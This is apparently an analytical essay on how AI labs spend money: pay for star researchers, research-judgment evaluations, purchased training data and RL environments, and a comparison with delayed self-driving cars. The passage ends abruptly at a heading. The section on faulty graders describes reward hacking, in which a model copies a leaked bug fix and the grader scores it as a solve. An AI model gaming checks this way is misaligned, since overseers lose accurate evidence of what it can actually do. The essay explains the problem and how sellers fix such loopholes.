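A $300 million package over four years costs $75 million a year. To see whether that is worth paying, suppose a researcher's judgment makes a lab's research compute slightly more productive, by stopping bad experiments early or choosing better ones. The yearly value is then roughly:

value = percentage gain × yearly spending on research compute

OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, so a 1% gain would have been worth $80 million, slightly more than the package costs. In 2026 OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute. If half of that goes to research, the same researcher's 1% gain would be worth $250 million a year.

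| Yearly research compute | Value of a 1% gain | Gain needed to cover $75 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 7.5% |
| $8 billion | $80 million | 0.9% |
| $25 billion | $250 million | 0.3% |

So we should expect pay for top researchers to rise with compute budgets, and small labs to lose them. Record pay is therefore a weak sign of faster research. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumed, making compute 1% more productive speeds up research by 0.5%, which saves about two days a year.

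The calculation overstates the value of elite researchers in some ways. A lab should compare a recruit with the next-best person it could hire, not with hiring no one. The gains from different recruits also overlap, since two people who would both have stopped the same doomed experiment save its cost only once. And a lab has to guess the 1% because it can't observe it, so when several labs bid for the same person, the winner is likely to have guessed too high.

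On the other hand, the money is small for these companies. If all ten of the offers WIRED reported had been worth the full $300 million over four years, and all ten people had accepted, Meta would have paid them $750 million a year, or about 1% of its 2025 capex. A company that has already decided to spend about a hundred times as much on capex has good reason not to economize on the people who direct that spending.

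### What a move does to progress overall

Much of this spending moves researchers between labs without speeding up AI progress overall. Suppose a researcher adds value equal to 1% of any lab's spending on research compute. If the researcher moves between two labs that each spend $8 billion a year, the new employer gains $80 million a year and the old one loses the same amount. If the researcher instead moves from the $8 billion lab to one that spends $25 billion, the total value rises by $170 million a year, or about half a percent of the two labs' combined spending on research compute.

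The 2025 moves probably did not improve this match. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised recruits "unparalleled compute", as Meta (2025) told investors that July. But Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab ended 2025 with about 1 million H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. A researcher who went from OpenAI to Meta probably influenced less compute in total, though perhaps shared it with fewer colleagues.

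Researchers who change labs can also spread methods. When Meta hired Trapit Bansal, who helped create OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, Meta had no public reasoning model of its own. Spreading methods this way helps a lab that is behind more than it advances the frontier. Meta could also have learned a good deal without hiring anyone, since the Chinese lab DeepSeek had published its method for training a reasoning model in January 2025. Still, a lab that knows what has failed elsewhere wastes less compute, which reduces the duplication effect.

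When a lab hires away a star researcher, the main harm is to the team left behind. Its size depends on how much colleagues rely on the star, which economists have measured in academic science.

### What happens when a star disappears

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Studying unexpected deaths avoids a problem with ordinary departures, which often happen when a group is already in trouble. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. The loss was greatest for coauthors who worked on similar ideas, and being in the same place mattered less, so they probably missed the star's ideas more than the star's presence or connections.

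For a team of 20 close collaborators, a 5–8% loss equals the work of 1 to 1.6 people, which is significant but wouldn't cripple a lab.

Fabian Waldinger used a different natural experiment, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities from 1933. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed, and compared departments that lost many colleagues with those that lost few or none. It found no effect on the productivity of those who remained, even where the dismissed scientists were outstanding. An earlier version of the study did find that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by roughly an eighth in physics and a sixth in chemistry.

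The dismissal of professors in Nazi Germany hurt students more than established colleagues. About 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the quality of a department's faculty made its doctoral students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal. If AI labs are similar, losing a star researcher hurts a lab mostly because junior researchers miss the chance to learn from that person, and the effect takes years to show.

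His later *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) comes closest to addressing the choice between people and equipment, by comparing the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals. This is good evidence that top scientists are hard to replace, but weaker evidence on how to divide an AI budget, because AI researchers can do almost nothing without chips, while 1930s mathematicians needed very little equipment.

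All of these studies concern people who died or were driven out. A researcher who changes labs keeps working, so the new team may gain what the old team loses. Losing a star may even help a field. Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the deaths of eminent scientists again in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* and found that outsiders published more in the star's field afterward, and that their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Stars can hold a field to their own approach, and presumably they can do the same in a lab.

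### Did it work for Meta?

Meta's models are far more competitive than before the hiring. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the new lab's first model in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring spree began. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026), but the version that earned this score was available only to selected partners. Wheatley's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported the company's claim, which by October was fair on standard benchmarks. Lambert placed Meta's newest closed model, Muse Wonder, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

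The recruits' effect is hard to separate from that of compute, which rose at the same time. Meta's quarterly capex went from $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $31.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Zuckerberg used the promise of compute to attract people. Meta also put its AI work under new leaders and gained closer ties to a major data supplier, and by then the basic recipe for reasoning models was public.

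Meta was likely to rebound even without the star researchers. It went on its hiring spree because Llama 4 had disappointed, and a company that has just had an unusually bad result will often do better next time whatever it changes. We can't isolate the effect of the star researchers because there is no similar lab that bought the same chips without hiring any.

Judging by Meta's case, I think elite hiring, together with a lot of compute, can bring a struggling lab near the frontier in a little over a year. Meta has not overtaken the leaders, so the direct gain for the frontier looks small.

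### Can AI supply the judgment?

If labs pay stars for their judgment about experiments, AI that has such judgment should affect what they pay. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the judgment of AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, with at least two experts on each. The experts and models only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Each had 40 hours on a single H100.

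Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much compute a model needed to match the best expert attempt on each task:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed ÷ compute the model needed, for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it could do in about 17 hours what took the best expert 40. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

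A multiplier of 2.3 is far larger than the 1% in the earlier calculation. It almost certainly doesn't apply to a lab's whole research program, where it would be worth more than every star researcher put together. Given the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5 finished only 14% further above a naive baseline than the experts did, so its advantage was mostly speed. The tasks also had a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

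None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something. The experts were not necessarily stars. Their time was valued at $119 an hour, while pay of $75 million a year is about $37,500 an hour.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which may be most of what the highest-paid researchers are hired to do. That skill is hard to measure even in people. Anthropic built a separate test, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time, even though it had deliberately looked for cases where people agree. If experts often disagree about which project is better, a lab bidding for a researcher's taste can't be very sure how good that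 taste is.

I expect cheap AI judgment to lower the premium for people who are good at running a series of experiments toward a known goal, because any lab can rent that skill and buy more of it with extra inference. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient but cost 53% more, and the uncertainty range includes no gain. The premium for people who choose the right goal could rise, because each person's choice will direct far more agents and chips.

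Better AI judgment could affect overall progress much more than the bidding war, because it adds to the world's supply of judgment instead of moving it between labs. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues, that results from one chip carry over to frontier research, and that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it has at designing experiments.

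## Buying expert data and training environments

A researcher can work for only one lab at a time, but a data company can sell the same training tasks to several. Spending on data is therefore more likely than the bidding war for researchers to speed up AI progress overall, provided that what models learn from these tasks carries over to others.

Labs buy expert work, licensed text and media, and reinforcement-learning environments. For supervised fine-tuning, experts write good answers to questions in their field, and the lab trains its model to predict those answers token by token. Experts also compare the model's own answers. The lab trains a second model to predict which answer an expert would prefer, then uses those predictions as scores for training the first. Some experts write rubrics, checklists that an automatic grader can apply to any number of answers.

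AI developers mostly use licensed books, articles, images and video for pretraining. Some licenses also let a chatbot quote a publisher's latest articles, which helps customers but doesn't train the model.

In a reinforcement-learning environment, a model practices tasks in a simulated setting, such as a copy of a website, and a grader scores its attempts.

### One environment, from task design to model update

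Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for Epoch AI. One environment they describe is a copy of Excel in which the model has to summarize raw sales data in a table of revenue by region.

An expert in this kind of work writes the instruction, supplies the data and makes a correct reference table. Engineers build the copy of Excel and decide what the model can do in it, such as clicking cells or typing formulas. They also write the grader, which compares the model's table with the reference. The seller then has a current model try the task many times. If it never succeeds, another person attempts the task without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible.

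During training, the model might attempt the task 64 times. Its attempts differ because it chooses each token partly at random. Suppose 8 attempts succeed and score 1, and the other 56 score 0. A common training method called GRPO compares each attempt with the average:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The average here is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The lab then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely.

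If all 64 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already passes at least 2–3% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73% at a 2% pass rate, but only 6% at a 0.1% pass rate. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves, and one interviewee suggested replacing them with harder ones once the model passes about 70% of the time.

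The environment itself lasts longer. SemiAnalysis reports that labs reuse environments for later models and feed records of earlier attempts back into training.

### The cost of practice

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 and that $20,000 is possible but rare. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of copying a website at about $20,000. A faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000.

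The model's attempts use a lot of compute. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes 64 attempts per task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task for one training run, or $2,400 if the lab uses the task in five runs. The table applies these figures to a website copy with 200 tasks, at an assumed $1,000 per task.

| | Per task | 200 tasks |
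|---|---|---|
| Website copy | $100 | $20,000 |
| Tasks and graders | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Compute for five training runs | $2,400 | $480,000 |
| Total | $3,500 | $700,000 |

The lab gets 64,000 attempts and spends more than two-thirds of the money on compute. If a quarter of the tasks are useless because they are impossible, too easy or badly graded, only 48,000 attempts are useful, and each useful task costs about $4,700. If paying $1,500 per task would eliminate the bad ones, the cost per useful task would fall to $4,000.

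Erdil and colleagues used similar reasoning to predict that labs would soon spend a few thousand dollars per task. They work at Mechanize, which sells environments. Most of the prices Barber and Denain later heard were lower. The argument also depends on the price of compute. The $15 per million tokens is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, and a lab's own cost could be well below that. At $3 per million tokens, the cheap and expensive tasks in this example would both cost about $2,100 per useful task, so the lab would have little reason to pay for quality.

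### How much labs spend on data

Unaudited revenue figures for the companies that sell data give a rough idea of the market's size. Contrary Research collected figures for Surge AI, Handshake and micro1, which recruit experts and sell their work to labs. The Information saw financial documents from Mercor, a competitor. Scale AI's figures come from Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

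| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | | | Claimed by the company |
| Scale AI | $870 million | just under $1 billion | | Claimed by the company |
| Mercor | | about $360 million | $614 million (first half) | Company documents, reported by the press |
| Handshake's AI business | | | $1 billion a year | Reported run rate |
| micro1 | | | $500 million a year | Reported run rate |

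A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so at a fast-growing company it is far above what the company has earned so far. Mercor's run rate reached $2 billion in June 2026, and Sacra estimates that it was $3 billion by the end of October. Mercor's revenue figures also include what it pays contractors, which is about two-thirds of the total, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026). It therefore kept about $200 million of its first-half revenue.

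Scale's total includes software for businesses and governments. Several large labs stopped buying from Scale after Meta invested in it, but Scale AI (2026) says its data business grew strongly in 2025 and has become profitable.

Investors expect more growth. Mercor's chief executive announced in November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Two months earlier, Snorkel AI had raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Palazzolo reported a $750 million valuation for Fleet, which sells copies of popular apps (*‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*).

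Pay varies widely. In August 2026, Surge's recruiting subsidiary advertised $25–50 an hour for general work and $75–150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine or finance. Contrary Research says that most competitors hire in poorer countries at about $5 an hour. In China, platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals 100–500 yuan (about $15–75) for tasks that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

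In September 2025, Hovde estimated in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading lab spent roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. The same month, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. Whether it did so is not public. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, so $1 billion a year would be at most about 5% of its annual compute spending.

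The chief executive of Turing, another data seller, says AI companies spend 10–20% as much on data as on compute. Contrary Research applies that range to half of hyperscaler capex and gets a higher market estimate of $35–70 billion. That is probably far too high, because much of that capex pays for cloud services and recommender systems, which need little expert data.

Licenses for text cost much less. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's five-year deal with News Corp, which owns the newspaper, could be worth more than $250 million. The Journal later reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20–25 million a year. Reuters put Google's deal with the discussion site Reddit at about $60 million a year.

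In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay a much larger sum, $1.5 billion, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The sum is in court filings, so it is more reliable than the revenue figures above. But Anthropic got no new data for the money, since it already had the books. The judge had ruled that June that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had also bought and scanned printed books, which the judge allowed, so $3,000 is a poor guide to what a lab needs to pay for a book.

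### Do purchased skills carry over to new tasks?

If models generalized as well as people do, labs would need far fewer environments. Someone who has booked a few trips online can usually use an unfamiliar booking site. But according to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop its ChatGPT agent. Deeptune, a startup that Mercor acquired in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Foody says the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work that nobody has yet evaluated models on.

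A skeptic could see this as paying for one skill at a time. One founder told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Dataconomy reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an investor in the environment company Prime Intellect, is optimistic about environments but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically".

However, buying many environments doesn't prove that a lab's models generalize poorly. Business customers need software that works nearly every time, so a lab may pay to train its model on tasks it can already do fairly often. Testing models on tasks they weren't trained on gives better evidence of how well they generalize.

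Surge did this with CoreCraft, its simulation of a customer support department. *EnterpriseBench CoreCraft* (2026) reports that after Surge trained the open model GLM-4.6 on some of the tasks, the model's pass rate on the others rose from 25% to 37%. Its scores on three outside tests of tool use rose by 4.5, 6.8 and 7.4 points. The average outside gain was a little over half the gain within CoreCraft, which suggests substantial transfer to similar work. The outside tests also involved operating software, so the result gives little evidence about more distant skills. Surge also has an interest in showing that its product works.

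Models may generalize better from practice than from copying expert answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate a city using compass directions, then tested it with instructions such as "left" and "right". Practice through reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of each step on the new instructions from 81% to 92%, while further supervised training on correct answers lowered it from 81% to 1%. This was a small academic experiment, but it suggests that testing a model on near-identical questions is a poor way to judge purchased answers.

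Models can also write some of their own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu, Yue and colleagues had a model invent short programming problems, solve them and check the solutions by running the code. One version's average math score rose by 15 points, even though it trained only on code. Comparable models that other researchers trained on human-chosen programming tasks gained less than one point in math on average. This supports the view that a broad supply of tasks can build general skills, and that compute can replace some purchased data.

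Tasks that AI models write for themselves work best when a computer can easily check the answers. It can check code but mostly can't check a legal brief, so labs still need experts to judge what makes a good one. Kyle Corbitt of CoreWeave expects a shortage of compute to keep labs using human labeling for now, but expects them to favor compute in the long run, according to a summary of an interview, Web Directions' *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*. Meta relied heavily on AI-generated data for Llama 4, which disappointed, but this is only one model and it could have failed for many other reasons.

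When labs do buy human answers, a few good ones can be worth more than many cheap ones. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) fine-tuned one copy of a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and compared it with another copy fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written ones. Human judges preferred the first model's answers 53% of the time and the second's 26%, and had no preference in the rest. But the model had already learned its facts in pretraining, and the 1,000 examples mainly taught it how to present them, so a lab teaching a difficult new skill may need far more.

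Cheap labels can also be wrong. Surge rechecked a Google dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, which workers in India had labeled, and judged 30% of the labels to be severely wrong. The workers didn't know American internet slang and mistook excited swearing for anger. Surge charges 50% to ten times more than its competitors, so it benefits when cheaper labels look bad, but readers can check these mistakes for themselves.

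These experiments suggest that money can buy skills in work that someone can specify and grade, and that those skills partly transfer to similar work. The effect on the overall pace of progress is probably modest. Cunningham and colleagues use budget shares to reason about compute and researchers. The same reasoning implies that if data makes up 5–10% of development spending, doubling it would raise total research effort by about 4–7%. A lab also has to keep buying harder tasks for its models to keep learning at the same rate, because the models get too good for the old ones.

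A sudden increase in spending would buy less than that. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Contractors sometimes have a chatbot do the task for them, and one lab researcher complained of many useless, buggy website copies that sellers had built quickly with AI. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality.

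### Faulty graders and contaminated tests

A grader checks whether an attempt meets certain conditions, and a model can sometimes meet them without doing the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named this problem, called reward hacking, as a top concern. In one type of coding task, the model has to fix a bug in an old version of a program so that a set of tests passes. If the seller leaves the program's later history in the environment, the model can look up the original programmers' fix. The grader gives the copied fix full marks, and training then strengthens the model's habit of looking for leaked answers.

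Sellers fix such loopholes by repeatedly testing the task and revising the grader, which is part of what labs pay for. According to Web Directions, labs also buy from several companies, partly to avoid training on many tasks with the same flaw.

Contamination also makes it harder to measure what the money bought. Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data, so scores rise more than ability does. This can easily happen by accident, because some environments are built around well-known benchmarks. Surge sells training data and also runs eight public benchmarks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each cited at least one of them when releasing models in July 2026. There is no evidence that Surge sold anyone the answers, but a lab that trains on tasks written by the same experts in the same style could still do better on Surge's tests than on ordinary office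 work.

### When competitors get the same data

A competitor can gain some of what a lab learned from expensive data by training on the outputs of the lab's model. Anthropic says MiniMax did this with Claude. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Fortune that this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*).

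Competitors can also buy from the same companies. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as shared ones. The six largest Chinese labs reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. That figure is weak. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got it from two data entrepreneurs who relied on market-size estimates from Tencent and ByteDance executives. The $500 million also covers data services of all kinds, as EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out.

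Theft is another way to get expert data. A data breach at Mercor in March 2026 led Meta to suspend its work with the company. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* described specialized data as a rapidly vanishing American advantage.

Copying and shared suppliers reduce a leading lab's incentive to pay for new data. Some labs respond by making more of it themselves, which keeps their training priorities secret and avoids the seller's markup. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing" recently. Chinese labs also build many of their own environments because they found the data on sale poor, according to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026). As labs do more of this work themselves, the revenue of companies like Mercor and Surge will account for a smaller share of what the industry spends on data.

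## Autonomous driving: what happened when investment ran ahead of the technology

Self-driving cars arrived years late despite plenty of money and talent. In the mid-2010s, technology companies and carmakers bought startups, hired many researchers and promised driverless cars within about two to five years. Most of the programs behind those promises have closed. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, survived and now operates in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

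### What the companies promised

| Who, and when | Forecast | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license in four and a half years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 | 1 year, in one city |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Tesla began carrying passengers in Texas with nobody supervising in the car in 2026 | About 8 years, in limited areas |
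| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" ride-hailing vehicle in 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022 | Never arrived |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars would provide "the majority of Lyft rides" within five years | People still drive most Lyft passengers | Over 5 years so far |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in "dense urban environments" in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and stopped in 2023 | 3 years for a small service, never at scale |
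| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 | At least 5 years |

Waymo now plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its ridership is further behind the 2018 plan, which called for a million trips a day. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, suggested a national figure equivalent to about 130,000 trips a day, roughly an eighth of that target.

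Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors in October 2022 that the industry had by one estimate put more than $100 billion into driverless technology. The Information had counted about $16 billion of spending by 30 companies up to 2019. The larger figure probably includes acquisitions and the makers of sensors and chips. Even $100 billion is only about half of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

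Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015 by hiring around 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University and its robotics center. The Information later put the unit's spending at $2.5 billion. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In December 2020 Uber in effect paid the startup Aurora to take the unit, investing $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

Ford and Volkswagen committed about $3.6 billion to Argo AI, partly by contributing an existing Volkswagen business. They closed Argo in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were "a long way off". General Motors spent over $10 billion on Cruise between 2016 and 2024.

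Waymo has raised about $27 billion in four funding rounds since 2020, some of it from Alphabet, on top of what Google had already spent. The latest round, in February 2026, raised $16 billion and valued the company at $126 billion. Waymo also borrowed $5 billion in October 2026. Its history shows what a company can do with a great deal of money and a patient owner, but not that the money made the technology arrive quickly.

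### Why the money did not convert on schedule

A car that drives well in a demonstration may still be far from safe enough for paying passengers. The figures in the table are for a ten-mile demonstration and a fleet that drives 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo's average in the second quarter of 2026.

| Serious failures | Chance of a perfect demonstration | Failures per week across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
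| One per 100 miles | 90% | 39,000 |
| One per 1,000 miles | 99% | 3,900 |
| One per 10,000 miles | 99.9% | 390 |
| One per million miles | 99.999% | 4 |

A passenger or investor can't tell the last three rows apart, but only the last is good enough for a business. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about one injury crash per 265,000 miles. Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, has described the work as a "march of nines", in which each step, such as going from 90% to 99% reliability or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same effort. He recalled taking a flawless demonstration ride in about 2014.

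The later steps are hard because the remaining failures come from rare situations, which engineers often haven't imagined. Federal investigators found that Uber's software in Tempe did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, and so failed to predict her path.

Rare events can also affect a whole fleet at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat the dark signals as four-way stops, but some sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stalled in the street.

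Proving that a car is safe takes a lot of driving too. If a car has a fatal crash rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a company therefore needs:

miles without a fatal crash = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND applied this to the American death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Less severe crashes are more common, so testing for them takes fewer miles. At the human rate for crashes with serious injuries, about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough. Investment can pay for a larger fleet, which covers the miles sooner, but a major change to the software makes the earlier miles weaker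 evidence.

Regulators and geography slow expansion further. In California, companies need approval from one agency to run driverless cars and from another to charge for rides. Each new area also needs maps, depots, vehicles and local testing. In Dallas, Waymo opened to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. When Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced the public opening, driverless testing on the city's freeways had not yet begun.

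A lab with enough chips can offer a better language model to all its customers on the day of release, whereas Waymo has to buy more cars and sensors to expand its fleet.

### How one collision finished Cruise

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet.

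The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company later admitted giving federal regulators a false report. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it.

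The collision destroyed Cruise because the company needed regulators' permission to operate. Without it, Cruise earned nothing and gathered little new evidence of safety while its costs continued. How Cruise dealt with regulators probably did more damage than the crash alone would have.

Outsiders could not judge whether Cruise's cars were unusually dangerous. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an American road safety institute, identified 50 Cruise crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to police. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published its mileage as Waymo did. The failure ended Cruise's program but not the whole field, since Waymo kept operating in San Francisco throughout.

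### Did the funding retrenchment slow Waymo?

As interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, investors lost patience with driverless cars. Argo closed, and the truck company Embark, once worth billions, sold itself for about $71 million. Waymo cut over 200 jobs and shelved its self-driving truck program. Aurora, Amazon's Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese companies Baidu and Pony.ai kept going. Most of the survivors had a wealthy parent company or plenty of cash.

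Waymo's driverless mileage nevertheless grew quickly. The monthly averages below come from cumulative totals given by Waymo (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), Waymo (2024), CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) and Waymo's current safety page.

| Period | Driverless miles per month |
|---|---|
| February to October 2023 | 0.7 million |
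| November 2023 to June 2024 | 1.9 million |
| July 2024 to September 2025 | 7.0 million |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 16.0 million |

Before this, Waymo had taken years to reach its first million miles, so its rapid growth coincided with the retrenchment. But this is weak evidence that funding doesn't matter. Waymo had raised $2.5 billion in 2021 and was deploying technology it had developed over the previous decade. The effects of a cut in research spending in 2023 might appear only years later, and nobody knows how far Argo or Cruise would have got with steadier funding. The retrenchment clearly reduced the number of companies developing self-driving cars, though it apparently didn't delay Waymo.

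### The service in late 2026

Waymo's recent growth has been uneven. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September 2026, up 50% from a year earlier. But third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's, partly because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its cars carried no passenger for 48% of their miles.

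The company is still expanding more slowly than it hoped. When it announced its $16 billion round in February, it operated in six metropolitan areas and said the money would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026. By the end of October it had added about nine.

By Waymo's own calculation, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. The human benchmark leaves out freeways. Quartz reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

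The independent IIHS study supports the broad conclusion but found a smaller effect. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer crashes that caused injuries. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and Austin showed no improvement, though the sample there was small.

Tesla is well behind Waymo but growing quickly. It launched its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. By September 3, 2026, it had passed one million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), published by the electric-car site Electrek, puts Tesla's best week at 558,000 miles, a seventh of Waymo's weekly average in the spring. Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles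 in December, but Kothari could not establish whether that total included supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

China has a service about as large as Waymo's. Baidu's Apollo Go said its driverless rides had peaked at over 250,000 a week in October 2025. Pony.ai was then approaching 1,000 vehicles and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. So the technology did not depend on one company's approach.

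Driverless taxis were delayed, and most of the companies that promised them failed. The first public service was about a year late, and services at the promised scale will be at least five years late. In 2018, Waymo expected to put 20,000 Jaguars on the road in about four years. If it meets its current target, building a fleet of that size will have taken nearly ten. Musk predicted "complete autonomy" within two years. Ten years later, it still hasn't arrived in the full sense, since IIHS confirms that no car can drive itself under all conditions. These forecasts underestimated the time needed by a factor of roughly two to five.

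### How far the analogy reaches

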